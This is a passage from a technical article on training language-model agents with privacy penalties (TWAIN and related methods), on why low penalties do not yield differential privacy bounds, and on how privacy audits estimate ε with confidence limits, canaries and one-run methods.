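A penalty based on a judge that looks for mentions of private facts did poorly at 60 steps, as the table shows. After 120 steps, the advantage fell to 2.3 and task success was 95.1%, both better than TWAIN's main result. TWAIN's main benefit over the simpler penalty on this task was therefore that it worked in about half the training time. The carefully built twins also made little difference. Comparing the customer with a random person from another task gave an advantage of 0.8, because the private facts in these tasks had nothing to do with the purchase.

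The twins mattered more in a second experiment, where the agent writes messages on a user's behalf and the recipient should not learn certain facts. TWAIN lowered the advantage from 59.1 to 19.4 there, while a random comparison left it at 33.2. At 19.4, the recipient still guesses right about 60% of the time. The secret is often what the message is about, which makes it hard to leave out. When He and colleagues strengthened the penalty by raising λ from 0.1 to 0.15, the messages became less helpful and the advantage stayed near 20.

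A higher λ did not improve privacy in the shopping task either. Doubling it from 0.5 to 1 lowered task success to 76.0%, and the advantage rose from 3.1 to 7.8. That rise may be chance, since each setting had only one training run.

Two further tests tried to make the observer stronger. First, He and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-8B to recognise customers from each agent's sessions. It reached an advantage of 86.3 against the untrained agent but only 0.2 against TWAIN. The 0.2 is weak evidence of privacy, because the general-purpose Qwen3-32B reached 3.1 against TWAIN, so the special training had not produced a stronger attack. In the second test, an observer combined the evidence from eight sessions by the same customer. Its advantage against TWAIN rose from 4.5 to 9.4, which shows that small leaks add up over a customer's repeated sessions.

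He and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The stores were simulations, and the assistant asked one scripted question, whereas a real assistant could ask follow-up questions. Automatic checks filtered the twins, but nobody inspected every pair by hand. The observers came from two model families, and a stronger observer might find more, so every measured advantage is a lower bound on the true advantage. Each trained agent came from a single run. Qwen3-32B wrote the twins for both training and testing, so the test pairs may resemble the training pairs more than real customers' secrets would.

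### Matching words or matching scores

In the same month, researchers at Meta published a related method in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026). They wanted a chatbot to give equally good answers whether the user is Black or white, a woman or a man. Their aim was fairness, and their setup had no observer trying to work out who the user was. They too trained on pairs of prompts, and they tested two ways of comparing long answers.

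The researchers built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. A language model sorted the pairs under a policy the researchers had developed with domain experts. In 1,737 pairs, both prompts should get the same answer, as with a question about cooking. In 379, the answers should differ, for example when the user asks for notable female or male film-makers. In the other 466, either is reasonable. The main experiments used only the pairs that call for the same answer.

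The researchers started with a chatbot fine-tuned on conversations that never refer to people. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to get high scores from a *reward model*, which rates answers for quality. Without a penalty, the answers got better overall but differed more between groups. The reward model contributed to this gap, since it gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man.

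One version of the penalty measures how much the model's probabilities for the next token change, at each point in an answer, when the race or gender in the prompt changes. The model learned to keep this difference very small and did well on tests with fixed answer choices, but its longer answers still diverged. When asked about the role of a "male change management executive", the model described a general job, but for the female executive it added a duty to champion gender inclusion. The average difference in next-token probabilities for this pair was about 0.007, where 0 means identical.

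A small average still allows this. Suppose the model would choose a different token for the two prompts only 1% of the time. Over an answer of 500 tokens, the chance that it does so at least once is more than 99%, and one different word early on can change the rest of the answer. The penalty also applies to harmless differences, such as "he" in place of "she".

In the simplest form of the other approach, the penalty grows with the gap between the average quality scores of the two sets of answers. Because the reward model is biased towards some groups, Demir and colleagues also developed a version that scores both sets under the same prompt. The software takes the answers written for a man, changes "he" to "she" and so on, and scores them as if they had been written for the woman. Any remaining gap then comes from the answers, not from the prompt's effect on the reward model's scores.

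Three language models that judged the open-ended answers rated this version highest. With ordinary training, the chatbot advised a user with a Black grandmother to seek "culturally competent" help in choosing health insurance, but didn't give that advice to a user with a white grandmother. With the penalty, it gave both users similar practical steps. However, Demir and colleagues report that all their penalties slowed the growth of bias but none prevented it.

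Matching the scores of two answers would be a poor way to protect a secret, because equally good answers can still reveal which prompt they belong to. A shopping agent could praise the thrift of every customer in debt and the good taste of everyone else, and it would receive no penalty if both messages earned the same score. TWAIN avoids this problem by penalising any difference that lets the distinguisher tell the two groups apart, even if it doesn't affect quality.

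### The case for penalties

Penalties can catch leaks that a list of forbidden words would miss, such as the agent's vague remark about the glove buyer's finances. Instructions can make a model mention private facts less often without stopping the leak. When He and colleagues told another model, Llama-3.1-8B, to protect privacy, the share of sessions that mentioned a private fact fell from 50.8% to 9.4%, but the observer's advantage was still 46.9.

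A penalty also works without a formula for the secret's influence. One line of arithmetic gives the sensitivity of an average salary, but no such calculation is available for how far a debt can shift an agent's choice of words over a whole conversation. TWAIN only requires running the agent on both versions of the message and comparing the results.

The strongest argument for a penalty is usefulness. Removing private details from the customer's message before the agent read it gave the lowest advantage in the table, but the agent then completed only about a third of its tasks. For secrets in training data, *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a penalty directly with differential privacy.

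One method splits the training data in half and trains a reference model on one half. The model that the developer will release trains on the other half, with a penalty on every token to which it gives a higher probability than the reference model does. Both models can learn the format of a phone number, but only one trains on a particular applicant's number, so the penalty falls mainly on what the model has memorised, and nobody has to mark the sensitive passages in advance. At a weight of 1, the penalty exactly cancels the ordinary training pressure to learn such a token.

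In one test, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues hid 20 random four-digit numbers in a training set of 2,000 job applications. An ordinary model memorised them almost perfectly. With the penalty, measured leakage fell close to that of a model that had never seen the data, and prediction error on the main task hardly changed. Differentially private training could also reach that level, but with several times the error of the ordinary model. The comparison measures leakage by only a handful of scores, so it leaves out the protection that differential privacy's proven bound gives against other attacks. The researchers call their method "an empirical defense rather than a formal guarantee", and they did not test it against attackers who adapt to it.

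## Why a low penalty does not amount to a bound

After training with a penalty, a developer has a number that measures how differently the model treats paired inputs. This number is often close to zero, but that doesn't show that the model is private. The number is an average, it covers only pairs that somebody generated, and training balances lowering it against keeping the model useful. It may also measure the wrong kind of difference. If the model's output involves no randomness, any difference violates the definition of differential privacy.

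### An average over generated pairs

A model that gives the secret away completely on one of its 10,000 training pairs, and behaves identically on the rest, has an average difference of only 0.0001, although its largest difference is 1. With λ = 1, removing the leak would lower the penalty by only 0.0001, so any repair that raised the average task loss by more than that would increase the training objective.

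Real training runs can be much smaller. He et al. drew 8 pairs at each of 60 steps from a pool of 200, so each pair came up two or three times on average, and each customer had about ten sessions in total. If the agent revealed a given customer's debt in 1% of that customer's sessions, there would be a nine-in-ten chance that it never did so during training.

Even if the difference were zero on every training pair, most possible pairs would remain unexamined. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a customer allow about a million profiles, which form some 10 million pairs that differ in a single fact. Varying the request or its wording multiplies that number. A clipping rule covers all of these pairs because it applies the same arithmetic to every input. A penalty acts directly only on the sampled pairs, and the model's treatment of the others depends on how well it generalises.

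Some pairs can never come up in training. He and colleagues told the language model that wrote their twins not to replace a detail with a close relative, such as anxiety for depression, and not to change only a number or a name. This makes sense, since a twin with almost the same secret would teach the agent little. But a customer who owes $4,000 is then never paired with an otherwise identical customer who owes $400,000. In principle, an agent could treat each customer exactly like their own twin and still treat the two customers differently. The automatic checks also discard any twin whose message is less than 0.75 or more than 1.3 times as long as the original, so a long confession is never paired with a one-line request.

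An adversary who can choose the inputs will look for the pairs that training missed. This happened with adversarial logit pairing, a defence that trains an image classifier to give similar logits to a picture and to a copy that an attack has slightly altered. When Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked such a classifier under the conditions its designers had proposed it for, it labelled only 0.6% of the pictures correctly (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018).

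Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, reached a somewhat more favorable conclusion, finding that the method may give some protection, though much less than its designers had claimed. A variant that needed less computation only made damaging alterations harder for the usual attack algorithms to find. These classifiers had no secret to protect, but their designers had likewise inferred from a small difference on the pairs they could find that the difference would be small on other pairs. A merchant whose shopping assistant can ask a customer's agent any question can choose its questions much as an attacker chooses alterations to a classifier's input.

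### A price for leaking instead of a limit

A penalty subtracts λ times the leakage from the training objective but sets no limit on leakage, so training keeps any leak that improves task performance by more than the penalty it adds. In TWAIN's shopping task, λ is 0.5. If mentioning a customer's circumstances raised the success rate from 80% to 95%, the agent would gain from doing so as long as the average leakage score rose by less than 0.30. At a score of 0.30, a session is 1.35 times as likely to come from the real customer as from the twin.

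The formal problem posed by He and colleagues is to find the most useful agent whose total variation distance stays within a fixed budget for every observer who should not learn the secret. To make the problem trainable, they replaced this limit with a penalty of fixed weight, so the budget no longer appears in the training objective.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that replacing a bound with a penalty is often a mistake when the requirement is not negotiable. It gives a small example in which no penalty weight produces the desired result. In privacy terms, a model has one adjustable setting x between 0 and π/2, with task loss cos x and leakage sin x. The developer wants the lowest loss with leakage of at most 0.5. This occurs at x = π/6, where the leakage is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.87.

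Training with a penalty minimises cos x + λ sin x instead. For any λ below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where the model leaks everything and has no loss. For any λ above 1, it is at x = 0, where the model leaks nothing and has the highest possible loss. At λ = 1, both extremes give a total of 1, while a leakage of 0.5 gives a total of 1.37. As the developer raises λ, the leakage jumps from 1 to 0 without ever taking the value 0.5.

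It is hard to know in advance whether a given neural network has this problem, because checking would mean working out the trade-off near the desired limit, which is as much work as solving the original problem. Even when some weight gives the right leakage, finding it takes trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues describe a developer who wants to remove half of a network's parameters and needs seven training runs to find a suitable weight.

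Ramirez and colleagues propose stating the limit and letting the software adjust λ during training. The software raises λ while the model exceeds the limit and lowers it once the model is safely below. Others can then check the stated level, and relaxing it is a visible decision, whereas a developer who lowers a fixed λ can pass it off as routine tuning. This would supply the missing limit, but the limit would still apply to an average over sampled pairs. Ramirez and colleagues also note that a constraint satisfied on the training data need not hold on new data.

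### Without randomness, only exact equality will do

A deterministic model always gives the same output f(D) for the same input D. Let D and D′ be neighbours with f(D) ≠ f(D′), and let S be the set that contains only the output f(D). Then Pr[f(D) ∈ S] = 1 and Pr[f(D′) ∈ S] = 0, so the definition requires

1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ.

A larger ε doesn't help, because e^ε multiplies a probability of zero. So δ has to be 1, and with δ = 1 every procedure satisfies the definition, including one that publishes all the data.

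A deterministic model can therefore be private only if it gives the same output for every pair of neighbours. For training data, this rules out learning anything, because changing one record at a time can turn any dataset into any other, so the output would have to be the same for all of them. The condition is milder for a shopping agent, since neighbouring messages contain the same request. The agent may respond differently to different requests as long as the private facts don't affect its response at all.

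Penalties make differences small, but usually not zero. With the strongest penalty on the toxicity classifier, swapping an identity word still changed the predicted probability by 0.002 on average. If the software publishes unrounded scores, an observer who has a copy of the model and two candidate comments can score both and see which matches. A gap of 0.002 identifies the comment as surely as a gap of 0.5. Rounding to whole percentages would hide most of these gaps, but if the scores are spread evenly, about one pair in five would round to different percentages, and for those pairs δ is still 1.

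The same problem affects *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads. Some systems store them or send them to other machines. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in a standard model with random starting weights, two different prompts lead to different hidden states with probability one, and that ordinary training preserves this. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same state. They also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. A system that releases exact hidden states therefore has δ = 1 for essentially every pair of inputs.

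Their proof assumes the usual training loss, so it does not directly cover a model trained with a penalty. But a penalty that brings two hidden states close together still leaves them different unless it makes them identical. Nikolaou and colleagues also proved that their reconstruction works on noisy states, provided the noise is less than half the distance between the closest candidates. So a small distance can protect a prompt only when there is enough noise to cover it. (None of this applies directly to the text a model writes, because two different hidden states can lead to the same words.)

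Ordinary training uses random numbers to set the starting weights and the order of the records, but this randomness doesn't guarantee privacy for the hospital's patients. An attacker who knows the random seed can treat training as deterministic. For an attacker who doesn't, nobody has a useful bound on how much one patient's record shifts the distribution of the finished weights.

Adding randomness somewhere is not enough either. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum, 2022) examines methods that disguise a text by replacing each word with a randomly chosen similar one. The result always has as many words as the original. If two texts differ in length, an observer can tell from the length of the result which one went in, and the proof above applies with S as the set of all texts of one of those lengths. Designers of such methods therefore limit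 the guarantee to texts of equal length. A shopping agent would have the same flaw if it always skipped the store's question for customers in debt and always answered it for others, however random its wording was.

### What sampling at a temperature changes

Language models usually do choose their words at random. The model gives each possible next token i a logit uᵢ, and the software picks that token with probability

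pᵢ = e^(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ/T).

T is the *temperature*. When it is close to zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest logit, so it is nearly deterministic. At higher temperatures, the choice is more random.

Now suppose that changing the secret moves every logit by at most Δ. The numerator then changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/T). So does every term of the sum in the denominator, and therefore the whole sum. In the worst case one rises while the other falls, so the probability of any token changes by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/T). Each token thus satisfies the definition with

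ε = 2Δ/T and δ = 0.

Mattern and colleagues used this bound for a model that paraphrases texts to hide who wrote them, and *DP-MLM* (2024) used it for a model that replaces words. It is a case of the *exponential mechanism*, a standard method that picks an option from a list with a probability that grows exponentially with the option's score.

With Δ = 0.1 and T = 1, ε is 0.2 per token. These values add up over a message, so 50 tokens have a total ε of 10, or 20 if the temperature is halved.

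A penalty can reduce the differences between logits, but Δ has to hold for every neighbouring pair, every token in the vocabulary and every possible beginning of the message, including beginnings that the model would hardly ever write. A largest difference of 0.1 on the sampled pairs therefore cannot be used as Δ in the formula. *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) points out that raw logits have no theoretical upper limit, so their sensitivity is infinite. For one fixed network and a limited message length, there must be a largest difference, but nobody knows what it is. Both papers therefore enforce a limit by clipping the logits instead of relying on training to produce one.

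Many systems sample only from the k tokens with the highest logits, which breaks the bound even when Δ is known. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) explains that a change in the secret can push a token off this list, so its probability drops from a positive number to zero and the privacy loss is infinite. If two tokens are almost tied for the last place, a change of 0.001 in one logit is enough. If the token that drops off had a probability of 0.004, δ must be at least 0.004 for that one word. The formula 2Δ/T holds only if the software samples from the whole vocabulary or from a list that doesn't depend on the secret.

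### Small total variation, infinite ε

Even a limit proven for every pair can apply to the wrong quantity. A total variation distance of at most 0.03 gives ε = 0 with δ = 0.03, which is 3,000 times the 0.00001 that a developer might want. If the developer insists on δ = 0.00001, there may be no finite ε that satisfies the guarantee. The table compares two imaginary agents that a merchant can tell apart equally well from one session.

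| Agent's behaviour | Advantage in one session | Smallest ε for δ = 0.00001 | Advantage after 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the debt in 3% of an indebted customer's sessions, and otherwise acts the same for everyone | 0.03 | None | 0.95 |
| Opens with "Hello" instead of "Hi" 51.5% of the time for customers in debt and 48.5% of the time for others | 0.03 | 0.06 | About 0.24 |

The agent that states the debt mentions it with probability 0.03 for one customer and 0 for the other. The definition then requires 0.03 ≤ e^ε · 0 + 0.00001, which is false for every ε. Among a million indebted customers with one session each, this agent would expose about 30,000. The agent with the two greetings exposes nobody outright, and a merchant needs many sessions to learn much from it. A developer who looks only at the distinguishing advantage in one session would rate both agents the same.

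Gilbert and McMillan proved a related result that matters to anyone who trains a model to imitate a private mechanism. Suppose the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private and the imitation's output distribution stays within total variation distance α of the original for every input. The imitation then satisfies the definition with the same ε and with

δ + (1 + e^ε) · α

in place of δ. In general no smaller value is possible, except where α is so large that the guarantee is almost worthless anyway. At ε = 1, an imitation that is accurate to within 0.01 adds 0.037 to δ. To add no more than 0.00001, it would have to be accurate to within 0.0000027, and somebody would have to prove that for every input.

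### What TWAIN's theorem proves

He and colleagues proved a theorem that appears to avoid most of these problems. It fixes one request and two private profiles, and considers everything the merchant sees in a session. Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of these sessions for the two customers, and let ℓ be a session's exact log-likelihood ratio. The proof goes as follows:

1. If both customers are equally likely at the outset, the best strategy is to name the one for whom the session is more probable. The advantage of this strategy equals the total variation distance TV between P₀ and P₁, and no observer can do better.
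2. The average of ℓ over both customers and all their sessions is J = ½[KL(P₀‖P₁) + KL(P₁‖P₀)]. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio when the sessions come from the first of the two distributions.
3. A known result called Pinsker's inequality says that each of the two divergences is at least 2·TV². So J is at least 2·TV² as well.

Together these steps give

advantage of any observer ≤ TV ≤ √(J/2).

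If J = 0.02, no observer has an advantage above 0.1, so none can guess right more than 55% of the time. This holds however much computing power the observer has, and for anything they might infer from the agent's messages, searches and clicks. But J adds up over independent sessions. After 50 sessions with J = 0.02 each, the limit on the advantage is 0.71, and after 100 it is 1, the largest advantage possible. To prove δ = 0.00001 with ε = 0 this way, a developer would need a J of at most 0.0000000002 for a single session.

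The theorem is about the exact J, which TWAIN never computes. Computing it would require summing the probabilities of all the ways the agent could have produced what the merchant saw. TWAIN instead relies on its distinguisher, the frozen copy of the original agent. The observer in the theorem knows how the trained agent behaves, but the frozen copy has no such information. If training produced an agent that always wrote "Hello" for customers in debt and "Hi" for everyone else, J would be infinite and a merchant who had noticed the pattern would always be right. The frozen copy would have no basis for connecting either greeting with debt, so the penalty would be close to zero.

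That outcome is unlikely in the shopping task, where such a code would not help the agent buy gloves, and an observer trained on the agent's own sessions found almost nothing. But the theorem needs an upper limit on J, and an imperfect distinguisher's success rate gives only a lower limit on the total variation distance. The estimates of J can also be visibly wrong. The true J can never be negative, yet He and colleagues compare the advantage with √(J/2) only where their estimate of J is positive.

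If the ratio were exact, the mean score would limit every observer's advantage even with each session's score capped at 3. Let r be the smaller of a session's two probabilities divided by the larger. When the session points to the right customer, its score is −ln r, which is at least 1 − r. Since 1 − r is never more than 1, any cap of 1 or higher leaves this true. Averaging over all sessions then shows that the mean capped score is at least TV. An exact mean score of 0.1 would therefore limit every observer's advantage to 0.1.

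With the cap, the penalty no longer controls J and ε. An agent that states the debt in 3% of an indebted customer's sessions has an infinite J, so without the cap no gain in task success could outweigh the penalty. With the cap, the average score over both customers is about 0.06, and at λ = 0.5 the penalty is 0.03. Stating the debt would then increase the agent's total reward if it raised the average success rate by more than three percentage points. The cap can also remove the incentive to improve, because every session that scores above it receives the same penalty. In the message-writing experiment, scores reached 20, and a cap of 3 left a quarter of the training groups without any privacy signal. He and colleagues raised the cap to 10 for that experiment.

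The theorem also applies to one pair at a time, while training averages J over many generated twins. If J averages 0.0002 over 10,000 pairs, the average advantage is at most 0.01. But a single pair could account for the entire sum, with J = 2. The theorem then sets no limit for that pair, and an observer could have an advantage of 0.83 and guess right more than nine times in ten.

### When a trained property would count as a certificate

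A model trained with a penalty can still be certified if someone proves the bound, no matter how the model came to satisfy it.

*Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) bounds what any adversary can learn in a related problem, hiding which of two groups a person belongs to. It trains two encoders, one for each group, that turn a person's data into a list of numbers. Both encoders are invertible, so a standard formula gives the exact probability density of every encoded point from the density of the original data. The two densities make it possible to calculate the best possible adversary, rather than train one that may be too weak. If the total variation distance between the encoded groups is 0.1, no adversary can name the group correctly more than 55% of the time. Training lowers this distance, and the calculation certifies the value reached. The certificate is valid only if the density used for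 the original data is right. It also covers only group membership across a whole population, which is a weaker guarantee than protecting every individual pair.

A developer can check every case when the set of inputs is small and closed. For example, a classifier might only ever score a dozen fixed sentences, each with one of 35 identity words. Each sentence has 595 pairs of words, so the software can compute every difference and report the largest. If the classifier is deterministic, all the published scores for a sentence must be identical. The resulting certificate covers only those sentences.

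Nobody can list all the messages a customer might write to a shopping agent, so a privacy certificate for the agent needs a proof about the network or the software around it. For example, a developer could try to prove that changing the private facts never moves any logit by more than 0.02, whatever the request and whatever the agent has written so far. If the agent sampled from the whole vocabulary at a temperature of 1, a 50-token message would then have ε = 2. A penalty might make the logits similar enough across different private facts that such a limit would reduce accuracy only slightly, but the developer would still have to prove the limit or enforce it in software.

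## What an audit of one pair proves

A *privacy audit* attacks a system and turns the attack's success into a lower limit on ε. It uses the inequality that differential privacy imposes on every attack, solved for ε:

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate).

Suppose δ is 0, and an attack recognises an indebted customer 30% of the time but wrongly flags a customer without a debt 10% of the time. Then the system's ε must be at least ln 3, about 1.1. But the auditor has to estimate the two rates from a limited number of runs.

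### The procedure

D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere (2026), in *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms*, set out the full procedure for software that publishes data about networks, such as who knows whom. For the shopping agent, it goes as follows:

1. Fix a neighbouring pair, for example two messages with the same request, one of which mentions a debt and the other a new hobby.
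2. Run the agent many times on each message and record everything the merchant would see.
3. Use these runs to choose a distinguishing event, something that happens much more often for one message than for the other. It might be that the agent asks about discounts.
4. Run the agent again on both messages and count the event in these fresh runs only.
5. Calculate a lower confidence limit for the true-positive rate and an upper one for the false-positive rate. Auditors usually take Clopper–Pearson limits, which come from the exact binomial distribution. If each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, both hold together with at least 95%.
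6. Put the two limits into the formula:

ε ≥ ln((true-positive lower limit − δ) / false-positive upper limit).

If the result is higher than the ε that the developer claimed, the audit has refuted the claim at that level of confidence.

Suppose the agent asks about discounts in 300 of 1,000 fresh sessions for the customer in debt and in 100 of 1,000 for the other customer. The lower confidence limit on the first rate is 27.2%, and the upper confidence limit on the second is 12.0%. With δ = 0, these limits give ε ≥ 0.81, while the raw percentages would give 1.1.

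Even a perfect attack gives a modest number. If the agent states the debt in all 1,000 sessions for one customer and in none for the other, the false-positive rate may still be slightly above zero. At a rate of 0.368%, 1,000 sessions would pass without a false alarm 2.5% of the time, so 0.368% is the upper limit. By the same argument, the lower limit on the true-positive rate is 99.632%. The formula gives

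ε ≥ ln(0.99632 / 0.00368) ≈ 5.6.

The agent's true ε may be infinite, but this experiment can never show that it exceeds 5.6, as Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversary Instantiation*. Ten times as many runs raise the maximum by only 2.3, and showing that ε is at least 10 takes about 81,000 runs on each side. An auditor may be able to run that many shopping sessions, but when the secret is a training record, each run requires training a model. One set of 1,000-trial experiments on small classifiers took Nasr and colleagues 3,000 GPU-hours.

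### Why the true ε may be higher

The auditor may not choose the event that best reveals a violation. An auditor who searches the agent's messages for telling words will miss a difference in the order of its clicks. D'Silva and colleagues computed many statistics from each published network, such as how many connections people have, and found that the choice of statistic could determine whether the audit detected a violation.

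Rare outputs are a harder problem, because a better choice of event doesn't help if the event never occurs. An agent might reveal everything about the customer in one session out of 10,000 and behave identically for everyone in the rest. With δ = 0.00001, this agent violates the definition for every finite ε. But the probability that an audit of 1,000 sessions includes no such revelation, and so finds nothing wrong, is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%.

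Catching the leak once would hardly change the result. One leak in 1,000 runs puts the lower limit on the true-positive rate at 0.0025%, below the 0.37% upper limit on the false-positive rate, so the formula gives no positive lower bound on ε, even though a person reading the transcript would notice the leak. With a million runs per side, the auditor would see about 100 leaks and would still get only ε ≥ 3.0.

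### When runs can give an upper limit

If the observer sees very little, the same runs can also give an upper bound on ε for that pair. Suppose the merchant could see only whether the agent asked about discounts. In the example with 300 and 100 sessions, the true-positive rate is at most 33.0% and the false-positive rate is at least 8.2%, so ε is at most ln(0.330/0.082), or about 1.4. The four confidence limits hold together with at least 90% confidence, so at that confidence the pair's ε is between 0.81 and 1.4.

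A conversation has far more possible outputs than anyone can sample. An auditor can still put an upper bound on the probability of one named event, but doing so for small values of δ requires many sessions. To show with 97.5% confidence that the agent states the debt in fewer than one session in 100,000, the auditor needs about 369,000 sessions in which the agent never states it. Even then, the result doesn't cover other ways the agent could leak the debt.

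Kim, Varshney and Alabi (2026), in *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning*, explain the general difficulty for a related measure, the *Rényi divergence*, which developers often use to add up the privacy loss of DP-SGD. At order 2, one squares the ratio of an output's probabilities under the two inputs, averages the result over the outputs for the second input, and takes the logarithm. A lower limit on this divergence needs no assumption about the system, but an upper limit does, because a random quantity can have a huge average and still look small in almost every sample.

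For example, suppose an output has a probability of one in 10,000 for the customer in debt and one in a trillion for the neighbour. The squared ratio of these probabilities is so large that this one output raises the average to about 10,000 and the divergence to 9.2. A sample of the neighbour's sessions will almost certainly not include this output, so if the two customers' sessions are otherwise alike, the estimated divergence will be about zero.

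Kim and colleagues obtain an upper limit by assuming *bounded privacy loss*, meaning that the ratio never exceeds e^B for some known B. If Z is the average squared ratio in n sampled outputs, then with probability at least 1 − β

divergence of order 2 ≤ ln(Z + e^(2B) · √(ln(2/β) / 2n)).

Suppose 1,000 runs show no difference, so Z = 1, and β is 0.05. With B = 1, the upper limit is 0.28, which improves on the limit of 1 that the assumption already gives. With B = 5, it is 6.9, which is useless because a ratio of at most e^5 already keeps the divergence at or below 5.

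For a mechanism with δ = 0, a known B is a proven ε. So the auditor can tighten a privacy bound somebody has already proved or enforced, but cannot create one from runs alone. The formula also requires the exact probability ratio of every sampled output. An analyst can calculate this ratio for a noisy average salary, but usually not for an agent's session with a store.

### The choice of canary and the attacker's access

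When the secret is a training record, auditors usually plant a *canary*, a record added to the training data to measure how much the model leaks about it. In *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines distinguish three kinds of canary. Those drawn at random from the population measure the average person's risk, those from a minority group measure that group's risk, and those designed to be easy to detect come closest to measuring the worst case. In tests of software that generates artificial datasets, attacks on designed canaries were much more successful.

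Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026), in *Canaries in the Bank*, measured how much this choice matters for Private Evolution. In this method, a server proposes texts, users' devices vote for the ones closest to their own private texts, and the server receives only a noisy count of the votes. The proven ε was 1.695. The researchers varied the canary user and the proposed texts, and ran a million trials on each side of each pair.

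| Canary and texts on offer | Best lower limit on ε |
|---|---|
| Real user, server's ordinary texts | 0.27 |
| Real user, with added paraphrases of that user's texts chosen to expose them | 0.68 |
| Artificial user whose texts are random strings, with similar strings on offer | 1.11 |

The third audit shows that the method can leak at least 65% of what the proof allows. A developer who ran only the first audit might conclude that it leaks about a sixth of that. But the random strings look nothing like a real user's reviews, so the lower figures may be closer to typical users' risk.

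The attacker's access matters just as much. Nasr and colleagues attacked DP-SGD at six levels of access. The weakest attacker could only query the finished model about an ordinary record. Stronger attackers could design the record, see every intermediate version of the model, or insert gradients directly into training. The strongest could also choose the rest of the dataset.

With the weakest access, the attack on an image classifier with a proven ε of 4 had a true-positive rate of 1.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Applying confidence limits to these rates gave ε ≥ 0.31. The model may have been much more private than the proof guarantees, or the attack may have been poor. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, the lower limit on ε from the strongest attacker matched the proven value of 2, so nobody can prove a smaller ε for DP-SGD without restricting what the attacker can do.

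An audit should therefore give its attacker at least the access a real attacker would have. A merchant sees only the agent's behaviour in the store, so a *black-box* audit, which looks only at outputs, is appropriate if those outputs include searches and clicks. If a hospital publishes its model's weights, the audit should let the attacker read them.

### Choosing the event on the same runs

The fresh runs in step 4 double the computation, so many auditors skip them. They try every possible cut-off for their attack's score and report the one that gives the highest ε, using the same runs to choose the cut-off and to compute the confidence limits. This favours cut-offs that did well by luck. Someone who tests twenty independent events on a perfectly private system, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of getting at least one false alarm. Neighbouring cut-offs give similar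 results, so the effect is smaller for them, but it doesn't disappear.

In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) measured how often audits overstate leakage when the auditor picks the best cut-off on the same runs used to estimate the leakage. They ran 10,000 audits for each setting at 95% confidence on a simulated mechanism whose true privacy level they knew, so at most 5% should have reported more leakage than there was. The error rate rose with more data. In the worst setting, it was 1.8% with 100 runs per side, 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000.

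The researchers then repeated the main experiments of several published audits, using valid methods to calculate the lower limits. The new limits were 5% to 93% smaller than the uncorrected ones. The largest drop came from an audit of a model with a proven ε of 1, where the average lower limit fell from 0.54 to 0.04. These reductions are larger than the bias itself, because the valid methods set the limits lower than they need to. In the simulation, those methods overstated the leakage in fewer than 0.5% of audits, although 5% would have been acceptable.

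An auditor can avoid the bias by fixing the cut-off in advance, by choosing it on separate runs, or by listing the candidate cut-offs beforehand and dividing the permitted error among them. With 100 candidates, each limit then has to hold at a hundredth of the usual error rate. Dorseuil and colleagues recommend, as a default, a method that wastes less data. The auditor splits the runs into five parts, chooses a cut-off on one part and calculates the limit on the other four, using a fifth of the permitted error. The auditor repeats this for each part and reports the highest of the five limits. The auditor must also pick the method before seeing the scores, because reporting the best of several valid limits brings the bias back.

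The bias matters most when an audit leads to an accusation. If a system is correct, an auditor who claims an error rate of one in twenty but doesn't correct for the bias could accuse its developer of breaking the guarantee in up to one audit in five.

### Auditing with one training run

Training a large language model 2,000 times for an audit is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that needs only one run. The auditor prepares many canaries, perhaps 1,000, and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor scores every canary, for example by how much better the model predicts it than before training. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were left out, and can abstain on the rest.

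If training satisfies the definition with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1. The guesses aren't independent, because they all depend on the same model. But the coin flips are independent, and Steinke and colleagues proved that this makes a high number of correct guesses no more likely than if each guess were a separate draw with that probability. An auditor who gets 750 of 1,000 guesses right can report ε ≥ 0.98 with 95% confidence, and one who gets 100 of 100 right can report ε ≥ 3.5.

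In their main experiment, Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier with a proven ε of 4, using an attacker who saw every intermediate version of the model, and found ε ≥ 1.8. They chose the number of guesses after seeing the scores, which causes the same selection bias. When Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the experiment with valid methods, the lower limit fell by 34% for a model with a proven ε of 1 and by 13% for one with a proven ε of 8.

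The method also has limits that no correction removes. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, illustrate them with simple programs whose ε is infinite but which a one-run audit can hardly tell from private ones:

- A program publishes one randomly chosen record. The auditor learns about one canary and has to guess blindly about the others.
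- A program publishes its whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise nothing. The single run will usually be a harmless one.
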